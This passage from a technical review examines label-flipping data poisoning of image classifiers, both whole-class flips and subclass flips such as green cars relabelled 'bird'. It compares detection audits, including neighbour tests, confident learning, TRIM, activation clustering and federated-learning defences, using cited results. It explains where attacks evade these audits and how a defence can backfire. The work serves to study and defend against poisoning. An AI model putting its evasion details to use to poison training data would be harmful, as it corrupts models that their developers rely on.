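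Whole-class flips remain visible even in a corrupted test set. If the attacker relabelled every car, no test image is labelled "car" and the row for that class is empty. If the attacker relabelled 60% of the cars, 400 test images are still labelled "car", and a model that classifies every car as a bird has zero recall on them. If the attacker relabelled 40%, the model may still recognise cars. In that case, about 400 cars labelled "bird" count as errors even though the model classified them correctly, and the recall of "bird" falls to around 70%.

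The same problem may affect the slice-discovery benchmarks. In the mislabelled cases of Eyuboglu and colleagues, between 1% and 30% of a subclass had wrong labels, which is too few to change an ideal learner's predictions. Yet they included a case only if accuracy on the subclass was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. They assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so the test labels may contain the same errors. Some of the low accuracy would then come from correct predictions that the test counted as wrong. If so, the results for these cases partly measure how well the methods find mislabelled test images, rather than groups the model misclassifies.

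Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give a false sense of security and that developers still need accurately labelled, representative test sets. The most direct protection is to have people who did not label the training data check the test labels. In the green-car example, they would have to find six cars among roughly 1,000 images labelled "bird".

### Comparing a model with clean and poisoned ones

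Another approach tests whether the model as a whole behaves like one trained on clean data. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority posing as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. The authority gives the company a clean dataset and training instructions, then has to decide from the returned model whether the company secretly added training data of its own.

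The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones for reference. It shows the same images to the suspect model and to each clean reference model, and measures how far apart their outputs are. It compares outputs rather than parameters because parameters differ even between two honest training runs. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority uses all 28 reference models to set a threshold, and classifies the suspect model as poisoned if its score is above that threshold.

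Berta and colleagues report detection rates as Youden's J:

J = share of poisoned models detected + share of clean models cleared − 1

J is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Each of the 28 models was tested against the other 27. Half the models were clean and half were poisoned, so a J of 0.86 means the method classified 26 of the 28 correctly. The table gives results for models with ordinary training. The last column uses whichever set of comparison images worked best, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

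| Dataset | Network | J with test images | Highest J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | ResNet-18 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people) | ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

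The method worked better when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the company trains the model on images with small alterations chosen to mislead it. With alterations of moderate strength, J was 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, though with only 28 models the true J could be as low as 0.80. Four existing backdoor detectors scored between 0 and 0.43 on CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training. One of them, K-Arm, looks for small triggers, which these backdoors do not have.

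Detection was less reliable when the company knew the method and tried to evade it. In a test that mixed models trained to evade detection with ordinary poisoned ones, the highest J was 0.72, even with 180 reference models. The approach also takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its threshold as long as the task stays secret. A company that trained for less time than agreed could also trigger a false alarm.

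These detection rates probably do not apply to a subclass flip such as relabeling green cars. The poisoned CIFAR-10 models had learned to assign a whole group of unrelated images to one class; for example, they classified fruit and vegetables as horses. Each group consisted of 2,500 training images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset. The models often assigned other unfamiliar images to the poisoned class too, which would make these models easier to detect. A subclass flip changes at most about 30 labels, all on images already in the dataset, and would change the model's predictions on about six of 10,000 test images.

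The method also requires the clean dataset, which the victim of a label-flipping attack does not have. A developer with a smaller set of trusted labels could train reference models on it, but those models would differ from the suspect model simply because they had less data. For a whole-class flip, the trusted labels would be more useful as a test set, since the suspect model's recall on "car" would reveal the attack without any reference models.

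## Finding the flipped labels in the training data

A person can easily see the mistake in a photograph of a car labelled "bird", but it is hard to decide which of 50,000 photographs to check.

### Checking labels by hand

A reviewer who checks random images will find a whole-class flip almost at once. If the attacker relabelled all 5,000 cars, one label in ten is wrong, and a sample of 29 images has about a 95% chance of including at least one flipped label (1 − 0.9²⁹). If the attacker relabelled only the 30 green cars, the reviewer needs about 4,750 images for the same chance, because each flipped label then has a 9.5% chance of being in the sample, and 0.905³⁰ is about 5%. With only 16 flips, the reviewer needs about 8,500 images.

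Sorting the images by label first makes the whole-class flip even easier to find. Half of the images labelled "bird" are now cars, so checking five of them gives a 97% chance of seeing a car. Sorting doesn't help with the green cars. The reviewer would need to check about 480 of the 5,030 images labelled "bird", and a similar number in each of the other nine classes if they didn't know the target label.

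Finding one wrong label also proves little, because honest annotators make many mistakes. CIFAR-10N is a set of human annotations for the CIFAR-10 training images. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports that between 9% and 40% of CIFAR-10N's labels are wrong, depending on the label set used. Even 9% is about 4,500 honest errors, and a single green car labelled "bird" would look like one more of them. A reviewer would need to see several such cars before suspecting a pattern, and would have to check about 8,300 images on average to find five of the 30.

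Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect every sample in massive deep learning datasets. For CIFAR-10 it is tedious but feasible, since one person spending two seconds per image could check the whole training set in about 28 hours. At that rate, a million images would take 14 working weeks.

### Class counts and labelling records

Counting the labels in each class takes little effort. CIFAR-10 should have 5,000 training images per class, so relabeling every car as a bird is obvious because it leaves no cars and 10,000 birds. Relabeling only the green cars leaves 4,970 cars and 5,030 birds, which is also obvious to anyone who knows the classes should be equal. But few real datasets have classes of known size. If a developer collected 50,000 images at random and a tenth of the world's images were cars, the number of cars would typically differ from 5,000 by about 67, so a change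 of 30 would not stand out.

Records of who supplied each label can limit both attacks before they start. If the developer assigns images to annotators at random, an annotator who labels a tenth of the dataset sees about 500 cars, three of them green, so the local flip rate is at most about 10% for either attack. To flip 16 green cars, one person would have to label roughly half the dataset. This protection disappears if annotators can choose their own images or one vendor supplies all the labels.

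If the records show that most of the mislabelled green cars came from one account, the developer can recheck everything that account labelled instead of the whole dataset.

### Disagreement with nearest neighbours

Automatic audits give every training image a suspicion score, so that people can check the highest-scoring images first. One of the oldest methods compares an image's label with the labels of similar images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* describes a common version. For each image, the audit finds the k nearest images in feature space (k = 20, for example) and scores the image by the share of those neighbours that have a different label. A simple rule flags any image with a score above one half.

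The table shows what the score should be for each attack, calculated from the definition rather than measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that a car's nearest neighbours are always other cars. For the subclass flip, the result depends on whether the feature space groups green cars together or mixes them with cars of other colours.

| Attack and neighbours | Local flip rate | Neighbours that disagree with a flipped label | Neighbours that disagree with a correct label | Labels flagged |
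|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | 30% | 70% | 30% | The flipped ones |
| All cars | 70% | 30% | 70% | The correct ones |
| All cars | 100% | 0% | No correct labels left | None |
| Green cars, among green cars | 30% | 72% | 31% | The flipped ones |
| Green cars, among green cars | 70% | 31% | 72% | The correct ones |
| Green cars, among green cars | 100% | 0% | No correct labels left | None |
| Green cars, among cars of all colours | 30%, 70% or 100% | Over 99% | Under 1% | The flipped ones |

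When the local flip rate exceeds one half, deleting the flagged images makes the attack stronger. With 20 neighbours and 70% of all cars relabelled, and allowing for chance variation, the audit would flag about 1,430 of the 1,500 correctly labelled cars and only 60 of the 3,500 flipped ones. Deleting all the flagged cars would raise the local flip rate from 70% to 98%. If the flip rate were 30%, deleting the flagged cars would instead lower it to 2%.

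The audit catches a fully flipped subclass only if most of each image's neighbours are correctly labelled cars. Using more neighbours makes this more likely. With k = 100, at most 29 of a green car's neighbours can be from the 30 flipped green cars, and the other 71 or more will probably be correctly labelled cars of similar colours. However, the audit would then also flag correctly labelled images from any small, unusual group. Using more neighbours doesn't help against a whole-class flip, because there are far more flipped cars than any practical k.

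A subclass flip works when the classifier's feature space separates green cars from other cars. That same separation makes the neighbour test fail once most of the green cars are mislabelled, but the developer can run the test in a different feature space.

### Distance to class averages

Another audit compares each image with the average of every class. For each label, it averages the lists of numbers of all images carrying that label. An image's score is its similarity to the best-matching average minus its similarity to the average for its own label:

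score = highest similarity to any class average − similarity to the average for its given label

The score is zero if the given label already matches best.

This test should still flag the mislabelled images rather than the correct ones when more than half of a class is flipped. If 70% of cars are labelled "bird", the "bird" average mixes 5,000 birds with 3,500 cars, but the "car" average still comes only from cars. A mislabelled car is closer to the "car" average, so the audit flags it, and the 1,500 correctly labelled cars pass. The test fails only near 100%, when few or no correctly labelled cars remain to average. It might then flag some cars as probable trucks, which would at least get a person to look at them.

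The green-car flip barely moves any average, because 30 images are 0.6% of those labelled "bird". The audit should therefore flag green cars even at a local flip rate of 100%, provided they look more like a typical car than a typical bird. It would do worse with a group that doesn't resemble the rest of its class, such as amphibious cars relabelled as ships. These are predictions from the formula, and they assume that the wrong labels have not altered the feature space.

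### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published confident learning in 2021, and it has become a standard way of finding label errors. It uses a classifier's predictions in place of distances, in four steps:

1. Split the training set into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges a label it has already fitted.
2. For each class, average the probability that the models give to that class over the images labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
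3. Treat an image as probably belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold, taking the most probable class if several qualify.
4. Count how often each given label meets each probable class, and flag images where the two differ.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) calls such errors class-conditional. A whole-class flip fits this assumption, but a subclass flip does not. If an attacker relabels only green cars, a green car is far more likely than a red one to have a wrong label.

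To see why the assumption matters, suppose 70% of cars are labelled "bird" and the models give every new car a probability of 0.7 for "bird" and 0.3 for "car". The threshold for "car" is 0.3, while the real birds raise the threshold for "bird" to about 0.88. A car's probabilities reach the threshold for "car" but not the one for "bird", so the method identifies it as a car even though the models would classify it as a bird. In practice the probabilities would scatter around those averages, and the method would miss some of the mislabelled cars.

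Suppose instead that only green cars are mislabelled, with 70% of them labelled "bird". The other 4,970 cars keep the threshold for "car" high, at perhaps 0.9, and the threshold for "bird" is just as high. A green car with a probability of 0.3 for "car" and 0.7 for "bird" reaches neither threshold, so the method flags nothing. The same happens at a flip rate of 30%. Because the thresholds are averages over whole classes, they adjust to errors spread across a class but not to errors concentrated in a small part of it. If the models cannot distinguish green cars from other cars, they give all of them a high probability of "car" and the method catches the flips, but in that case the attack has failed anyway.

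### High loss and unusual gradients

TRIM trains a model on all the images, drops the m images with the highest loss and trains again on the rest, repeating until the set of dropped images stops changing. SEVER works in a similar way but drops images whose gradients pull the parameters strongly in an unusual direction. Researchers designed both to defend against attacks on overall accuracy.

Removal by loss works only if the model's predictions differ from the wrong labels. If 70% of cars are labelled "bird" and the model learns the majority label, the 1,500 correctly labelled cars have the highest loss. A developer who set TRIM to remove 3,500 images would lose all 1,500 of those cars. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrate this failure on artificial data with three groups of 20 points. After they added 30 mislabelled points to one group, bringing its local flip rate to 60%, TRIM discarded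 the genuine points and made the damage worse.

They also tried both defences on their face classifier, in which they had retrained only the last layer, and supplied each defence with the exact count of mislabelled images. At a local flip rate of two thirds, TRIM cut target damage from 48% to −2% in one group, from 31% to 6% in another and from 29% to 19% in a third. In the fourth, damage rose from 24% to 26%. With SEVER, damage was 17% or 18% in all four groups. On film reviews, TRIM made no difference to the smaller language model and reduced damage by about 8% in the larger one.

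TRIM did better here than the majority argument predicts, since two thirds is well above one half. This is probably because a network with only its last layer retrained cannot fully separate a group from similar faces, and the correct labels on those faces keep the loss on the flipped labels high. The increase in the fourth group is weak evidence of harm, because groups in this experiment had around 50 images, so two percentage points is about one face. The groups where TRIM changed almost nothing are more worrying. At a flip rate of one half, average damage was about 14% with TRIM and 19% without a defence.

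### Looking for a separate group under one label

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both designed to find trigger-based backdoors, look for a set of images that stands apart from others with the same label. They do not check whether a label suits its image. Activation clustering takes the trained model's features for all images with a given label, such as "bird", and splits them into two clusters, one of which may contain the planted images. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which those features vary most and removes the images that lie furthest out along it.

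Jagielski and colleagues tested both on the most damaged group in each of two tasks. The local flip rate was one half for the faces and two thirds for the film reviews.

| Task | Method | Mislabelled examples found | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% | 29.0% |
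| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% | 47.7% |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% | 51.7% |

Activation clustering found every mislabelled face but barely reduced the damage. The researchers think losing a quarter of the training set hurt the model about as much as removing the wrong labels helped it. Activation clustering also raised the error on other faces by 3.8 percentage points. Spectral signatures were slightly worse at removing mislabelled reviews than deleting 15% of the data at random, which would remove about 15% of them.

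Splitting each class into two clusters works better against a full whole-class flip than against a subclass flip. After a whole-class flip, the label "bird" covers 5,000 birds and 5,000 cars, and the split would probably separate them. The two clusters would be the same size, so a person would still have to look at the images to see which cluster is mislabeled. If only 30 green cars are mixed in with 5,000 birds, the two clusters are more likely to be birds in flight and birds on branches.

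### Auditing against a public encoder

The October 2026 study *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* compares these audits on FLIP, the trigger-based attack that changes only labels, with 1,500 flipped labels each time.

The study measures detection with AUROC, which is the chance that an audit gives a randomly chosen flipped label a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For flips meant to turn dogs with the trigger into cats, the neighbour test scored:

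- 0.546 with the features of the model trained on the flipped labels
- 0.967 with the features of DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels
- 0.995 with the features of the same type of network trained on correct labels

The last figure is only a comparison, since a developer with correct labels has nothing to audit, but it shows why the network's features become useless. The network's design suits the task well, but fitting the wrong labels moves the features of dogs mislabeled as cats in among those of real cats.

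The poisoned model's loss identified flipped labels better than its features did, with an AUROC of 0.757. But to catch 90% of the flips using the loss, a developer would also have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, compared with 2,082 using a class-average audit on DINOv2 features. For flips from truck to deer, the developer would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images using the loss and 69 using the audit.

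The study then trained new models on the images each audit kept. SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's designers recommend, looks for images whose features in the poisoned model are unusual. The study's class-average audit calculates an average for each class, leaves out the 20% of the class furthest from it, and then recalculates the average.

| Flips | Audit | Images deleted | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success rate |
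|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

About a quarter of the attack also survived on two other pairs, car to truck and cat to dog. Part of what survived for dogs is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels already classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. The rest may reflect how similar the classes are. In DINOv2's feature space, 265 dogs have enough cat neighbours for the label "cat" to look plausible, while no truck has enough deer neighbours for the label "deer" to look plausible. Cars and birds are presumably more like trucks and deer.

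An audit with a higher detection score could still leave the model less safe. On dogs and cats, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951), but after each deleted the same number of images, attack success was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with class averages. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a developer deletes only the top-ranked images, and among those confident learning had found about half as many flips as the class-average audit. The class-average audit was more fragile when the attacker knew which audit to expect and chose flips accordingly. It found 1.4% of those flips, while the neighbour test found 58.5%.

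### What the FLIP results say about the two attacks

The attack success rates in that study do not apply to label flipping without a trigger, because they describe images that contain a trigger. The finding about feature spaces probably still applies, because a network has to fit wrong labels in both cases, and the features it learns in the process are poorly suited to finding those labels.

FLIP also flips fewer than half of the labels in a class. It relabelled 1,297 of 5,000 trucks (26%) and 1,416 of 5,000 dogs (28%), so the experiments resemble the 30% rows of the neighbour table and do not test the 70% and 100% rows. An ordinary whole-class flip at 28% would do limited damage anyway.

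False alarms are the main obstacle to finding the flipped green cars. With its threshold at one half, the neighbour test flagged 2,981 images in the truck-to-deer experiment and caught 91.3% of the 1,500 flips, so about 1,600 of the flagged images were correctly labelled. If the attacker had flipped only 30 labels, the developer would still face about 1,600 false alarms. Deleting all the flagged images would be wasteful, but a person could check them in under an hour at two seconds each. This is about a thirtieth of the work of checking all of CIFAR-10 by hand.

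A person can also correct a label instead of deleting the image, though the study did not test this. Correction matters most when every label in a group is wrong. If all 5,000 car images are mislabelled, deleting them leaves the model with no examples of a car, while relabelling them repairs the dataset completely.

DINOv2 is an unusually good encoder for CIFAR-10. A simple nearest-neighbour rule on its features classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. The study did not test medical scans, satellite pictures or other images unlike those the encoder was trained on, where the neighbours may be less informative. It also did not test whether DINOv2 groups cars by colour, which would determine whether a fully flipped set of green cars could be detected.

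### Evidence that survives training

A developer who takes over a trained model may still be able to use it to audit the training labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* uses the gradient of each training example, which describes how that example would change the network's parameters. Once the network has fitted a wrong label, the gradient becomes small, but its pattern across the parameters remains. The audit discards the gradient's size, compares its pattern with the average pattern of each class, and flags the example if switching its label to the closest other one improves the fit.

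On the worst set of CIFAR-10N labels, where 40.2% are wrong, this approach scored an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 after the model had fitted nearly all the errors, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for loss. With a small vision transformer, the audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. Comparing the model's predictions with the labels found only 1% of the wrong labels. Checking 5,000 images took less than half a minute.

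The wrong labels came from human mistakes, web searches and random or class-dependent changes, so the paper does not show how the audit handles a deliberately flipped subclass. Thirty green cars labelled "bird" would hardly affect the average pattern for that class, which would make them easier for the audit to find. But a network that has learned a general rule for green cars may process them much as it does birds, so their gradients could look normal.

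### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some methods leave the wrong labels in place and try to stop the network from learning them. Robust loss functions, which Toner and Storkey describe as simple and needing little compute, reduce the penalty for contradicting a label. Other methods select which examples to learn from during training. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise* (2025) describes a family of these that treat a label as correct if the network learns it early and keeps predicting it.

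Selecting examples by what a network learns early in training works when most labels in each group are correct. In CIFAR-10 experiments at several error rates, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found that a network's agreement with the wrong labels first fell and later rose to 100%. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019), Song, Kim and colleagues pause training before that rise, collect a "safe set" of examples whose labels are almost certainly right, and resume training on those examples. They claim that this method makes training noise-free under any type of label noise.

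Bai and colleagues provide a counterexample in the closest published test of a fully flipped subclass. They divided CIFAR-10's aeroplanes into flying and landed ones and relabelled every landed aeroplane as a car, changing 2.7% of all labels. The network learned these wrong labels early because they were the majority among landed aeroplanes, so early stopping could not separate them from the correct ones.

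They then built a larger test from CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. In every broad class they flipped labels in one subclass to the next broad class, so that whales, for example, became fish. The local flip rate ranged from 60% to 100%, which amounts to 12% to 20% of all labels. A network trained on correct labels reached 85.2% accuracy. DivideMix, a well-known method, discards suspect labels but keeps the images, as does NoiseCluster+, a version of the researchers' own method.

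| Local flip rate in the flipped subclasses | Ordinary training | DivideMix | NoiseCluster+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.3% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| 80% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 68.5% | 70.3% | 73.5% |

The flipped subclasses make up a fifth of the test images. If all the lost accuracy came from them, ordinary training lost about 64% of its correct answers on them at a flip rate of 60%, and about 98% at a flip rate of 100%. So a subclass flip can cause a model to misclassify nearly the whole subclass without affecting the rest of the class, at least with 500 training images per subclass. The loss rises steadily with the flip rate, which looks more like the proportional memorisation that Chen and colleagues proposed than a sudden switch at a flip rate of 50%.

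DivideMix helped at 60% but added little at 100%, where it beat a simpler technique it includes, blending pairs of training images, by less than one point. It rejected most of the wrong labels in only three classes. Starting from a network pretrained without labels did not solve the problem either, because the network learned both correct and wrong labels faster. This does not conflict with the success of DINOv2, whose parameters stayed fixed during the audit.

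NoiseCluster trains the network well past the point where early stopping would end training. By then, the mislabelled whales form a separate cluster among the images labelled "fish". The method finds the clusters under each label, treats the largest as correctly labelled, and gives each of the others the label of the images closest to it. The network's features remain informative because it could fit the wrong labels without scattering the whales among the fish. After the researchers retrained only the final layer with correct labels, accuracy at the 100% flip rate rose from 68.5% to 81.7%.

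Clothing1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs from the internet, contains similar clusters of mislabelled images that nobody planted, such as sleep T-shirts labelled "underwear". So a developer who finds such a cluster cannot conclude from the labels alone that someone planted it. NoiseCluster reached 75.5% accuracy on Clothing1M, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training.

NoiseCluster would probably correct a whole-class flip at 70%, since the 5,000 birds would still be the largest cluster under "bird" and the 3,500 flipped cars would lie next to the images labelled "car". At 100%, the two clusters would be equally large, and no images labelled "car" would remain for comparison. NoiseCluster would also miss the 30 green cars with the settings that Bai and colleagues used, which require about 100 images close together to form a cluster. Lowering that threshold below 30 would let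 it find them in principle, but would also produce many more clusters of correctly labelled images for someone to check.

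## Federated learning, where the server cannot see the images

Federated learning trains one shared model on pictures that stay on the participants' own devices. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each of them trains it on its own images and labels and sends back the changed parameters, called an update. The server averages these into the next shared model. In the most common version, participants with more images count for more:

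new shared model = sum of (participant's images ÷ all images in the round) × participant's model

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a dishonest participant can exploit this weighting by misreporting the size of its dataset.

The server receives only model updates, so it cannot run any of the label audits that a developer with the whole training set could run, such as counting the cars, looking at them or comparing them with their nearest neighbours. It can only examine the updates and test the shared model.

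### Whole-class flips by some of the participants

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 simulated participants and trained for 200 rounds, choosing five participants at random for each round. Malicious participants relabelled every image of one class and otherwise trained normally. The researchers ran most experiments ten times and repeated them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

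When 40% of the participants relabelled their dogs as cats, the recall of "dog" fell to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The clean model recognised about 69% of dogs, so losing all of them would by itself have lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. The actual drop was only 3.9 points, probably because a model that predicts "cat" more often also gets more of the real cats right. In a run of experiments with fewer malicious participants, the recall of "dog" fell by 6.1 points and the recall of "cat" rose by 3.0, while the other eight classes together changed by less than 0.2.

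The table shows the loss of recall, in percentage points, for three pairs of classes. The second column gives the number of test images, out of 1,000, that a model trained without an attack already confused in the same way.

| Flip | Confused without an attack | 10% malicious | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird | 16 | 10.2 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Car to truck | 56 | 6.0 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
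| Dog to cat | 200 | 7.9 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that classes the clean model often confuses are not necessarily easier to attack. However, they measure the drop in recall in percentage points, which partly hides the effect because recall for dogs could fall by at most 69 points. As a share of starting recall, dogs lost the most at 30% and 50%. But cars lost a smaller share than aeroplanes, even though the clean model confused cars with trucks more often than aeroplanes with birds, so similarity between the classes is at best part of the explanation.

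The losses are also larger than the threshold of one half would suggest. The data were evenly spread, so when 40% of participants were malicious, about 40% of dogs had the wrong label, and an ideal learner would still recognise a clear photograph of a dog. Chance accounts for some of the difference, because if 20 of 50 participants are malicious and the server picks five, at least three are malicious in 31% of rounds. But most rounds still have an honest majority, so chance does not explain a recall of zero. Another possible reason is that the server averages models instead of pooling labels. A participant that has relabelled all its dogs trains on data in which no image is labelled "dog" and no label contradicts another, which may push its model further towards the wrong label than a mixture of labels would.

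Averaging participants' models can also protect a class from label flipping. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested flips from "circle" to "donut" during the fine-tuning of a shared image classifier. When one malicious participant relabelled 31 circles, 2.2% of those in the training data, the model classified 0.6% of test circles as donuts. When three malicious participants relabelled 888 circles, or 64.3%, the model classified only 12.6% as donuts. In pooled training data, most circles would have carried the wrong label, but the three malicious participants had only 34.3% of the weight in the average. The rest belonged to honest participants, whose data contained no flipped labels.

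The local flip rate mostly determines the outcome of an attack when one developer holds all the data. It predicts the outcome less well in federated learning, because the outcome also depends on how the flipped labels are divided among the participants and how much weight each participant has.

### When the malicious participants take part

A shared model recovers quickly from a whole-class flip once the flipping stops. Tolpegin and colleagues let malicious participants join only before round 75, and by round 200 the model's recall was about the same as without an attack. In a few CIFAR-10 runs, recovery took an extra 50 to 100 rounds. When the malicious participants joined only from round 75 on, the damage could last to the end of training.

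The last round alone had a large effect on final recall. The table compares runs where at least one malicious participant took part in that round with runs where none did.

| Flip | Malicious participant in the last round | None in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Car to truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog to cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trousers to dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
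| Coat to shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

With five malicious participants out of 50, random selection leaves all of them out of 58% of rounds. An operator could therefore release a badly damaged model or a nearly normal one from the same training run, depending on when training stopped. When a round had three or four more malicious participants than the round before, recall of the attacked class sometimes fell by 40 to 60 points. A server that measures the recall of every class after each round would detect such a drop and could return to an earlier model.

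Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that errors introduced early fade because the participants are all learning the same common patterns at that stage, so their updates are large, point the same way and overwrite the attacker's changes. Near the end of training, honest updates reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and mostly cancel out. Their evidence comes from a model that predicts the next word, but the reasoning applies equally to images.

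### Green cars in a shared model

The experiment that made green cars a standard example had 100 participants, ten of them chosen at random in each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues removed images of cars with the chosen feature (green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall behind the car) from the honest participants' data. They gave each malicious participant all but three of those images, labelled "bird", along with 640 ordinary images.

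In this set-up, every green car used for training was labelled "bird", a local flip rate of 100%. Mislabelled data still had no lasting effect when a single malicious participant took part in a single round. The average stayed close to the other nine updates, which came from participants with correctly labelled cars of other colours. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that mislabelled data became much less effective as the number of participants per round increased.

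Mislabelled data worked when the attacker controlled about 20% of the participants. An attacker who directly manipulated the participants' updates achieved the same success while controlling about 1% of participants, but that is a different and stronger attack than label flipping.

The 20% figure is hard to translate into a number of flipped labels. Twenty malicious participants with 27 green cars each have 540 mislabelled images, all copies of the same 27 photographs. An attacker who could only relabel the green cars already in the dataset would have 30 images to mislabel. The success rates were also measured on altered copies of only three green cars, although the model had not seen those three in training.

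The absence of green cars among honest participants also favours the attack. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) similarly excludes cars in front of striped walls from the participants' ordinary training data in its own test, so that only the attacker has them. In a real system with thousands of phones, some honest participants would probably have photographed a green car. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attack can still succeed if honest participants have similar images, but its effect on the shared model fades sooner.

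### Groups that honest participants rarely hold

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) collected photographs of Southwest Airlines aircraft, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, and gave them to malicious participants with the label "truck". The experiment had 200 participants, with ten in each round. The researchers call the method an edge-case attack because it targets images that a classifier would normally recognise but that are rare in the training data. It works like a subclass flip, with aeroplanes as the class and one airline's aircraft as the subclass, except that the attacker adds images instead of relabelling existing ones.

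Wang and colleagues then gave some of the Southwest photographs to honest participants, correctly labelled as aeroplanes. The attack was strongest when honest participants had none of the photographs, weaker when they had half, and weakest when they had 90%. The order was the same in four other tasks. In one of these, the attacker took 7s written in an unfamiliar style, from old Swedish church records, and labelled them as 1s. The researchers believe that training on correctly labelled images of the same kind erases the wrong association.

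The attack was still fairly strong when honest participants held half the photographs. This is roughly what we would expect from a threshold of one half, although the match may be accidental. The server chooses honest participants at random, so in many rounds nobody corrects the error.

Rarity therefore helps a subclass flip, because a rare group has few correct labels to counteract the wrong ones. In federated learning, there may also be long gaps between the rounds in which any correct label contributes. Wang and colleagues found that the wrong association still built up gradually when malicious participants took part only occasionally, provided training went on for long enough. A whole-class flip doesn't benefit from such gaps, because nearly every honest participant has some images of cars and corrects the model in nearly every round.

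### Why a whole-class flip shows in an update

The last layer of a classifier has one output unit for each class, which computes that class's score. The network then converts the ten scores into probabilities. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, start from a standard result about cross-entropy. For a single image, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is

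error = p − y

where p is the probability that the model gives to the class, and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. This error determines how strongly the image changes the parameters of that class's output unit.

Suppose the shared model gives an image of a car a probability of 0.90 for "car" and 0.02 for "bird". If the label is "car", the errors are −0.10 for the car unit and +0.02 for the bird unit. If the label is "bird", they are +0.90 and −0.98. The flipped label reverses the sign of both errors and makes them much larger. The errors for the other eight units do not change, because y is 0 for those classes under either label.

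The table shows the sum of these errors for a participant with 500 images, 50 of them cars. It omits the other 450 images because they contribute the same amounts in every row.

| Participant's labels | Car unit | Bird unit |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | −5 | +1 |
| All 50 cars labelled "bird" | +45 | −49 |
| One green car labelled "bird" | −4 | 0 |
| 30 of the 50 cars are green and labelled "bird" | +25 | −29 |

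A whole-class flip is unmistakable in these sums, but a single flipped green car changes each of them by only one. Two honest participants can easily differ by that much. For example, if one of them has a hard-to-recognise car to which the model gives a probability of only 0.05 for "car", that image alone moves the sum by nearly 0.9.

A subclass flip leaves a stronger mark when one participant holds all the green cars, as in the last row. The mark is then more than half as strong as that of a whole-class flip. The malicious participants in the green-car experiment, each with 27 mislabelled cars and about 64 ordinary ones, would have left a similar mark. If 30 green cars were instead spread at random over 100 participants, most participants would have none and most of the rest would have one.

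These sums describe the start of a participant's local training. The errors shrink as the participant's model fits the wrong labels, so the finished update does not match the sums exactly. Jebreel and colleagues measured real updates by training one participant twice from the same shared model of about 11 million parameters, first with correct labels and then with every cat labelled "dog".

| Part of the update | Size with correct labels | Size with flipped labels | Angle between the two |
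|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
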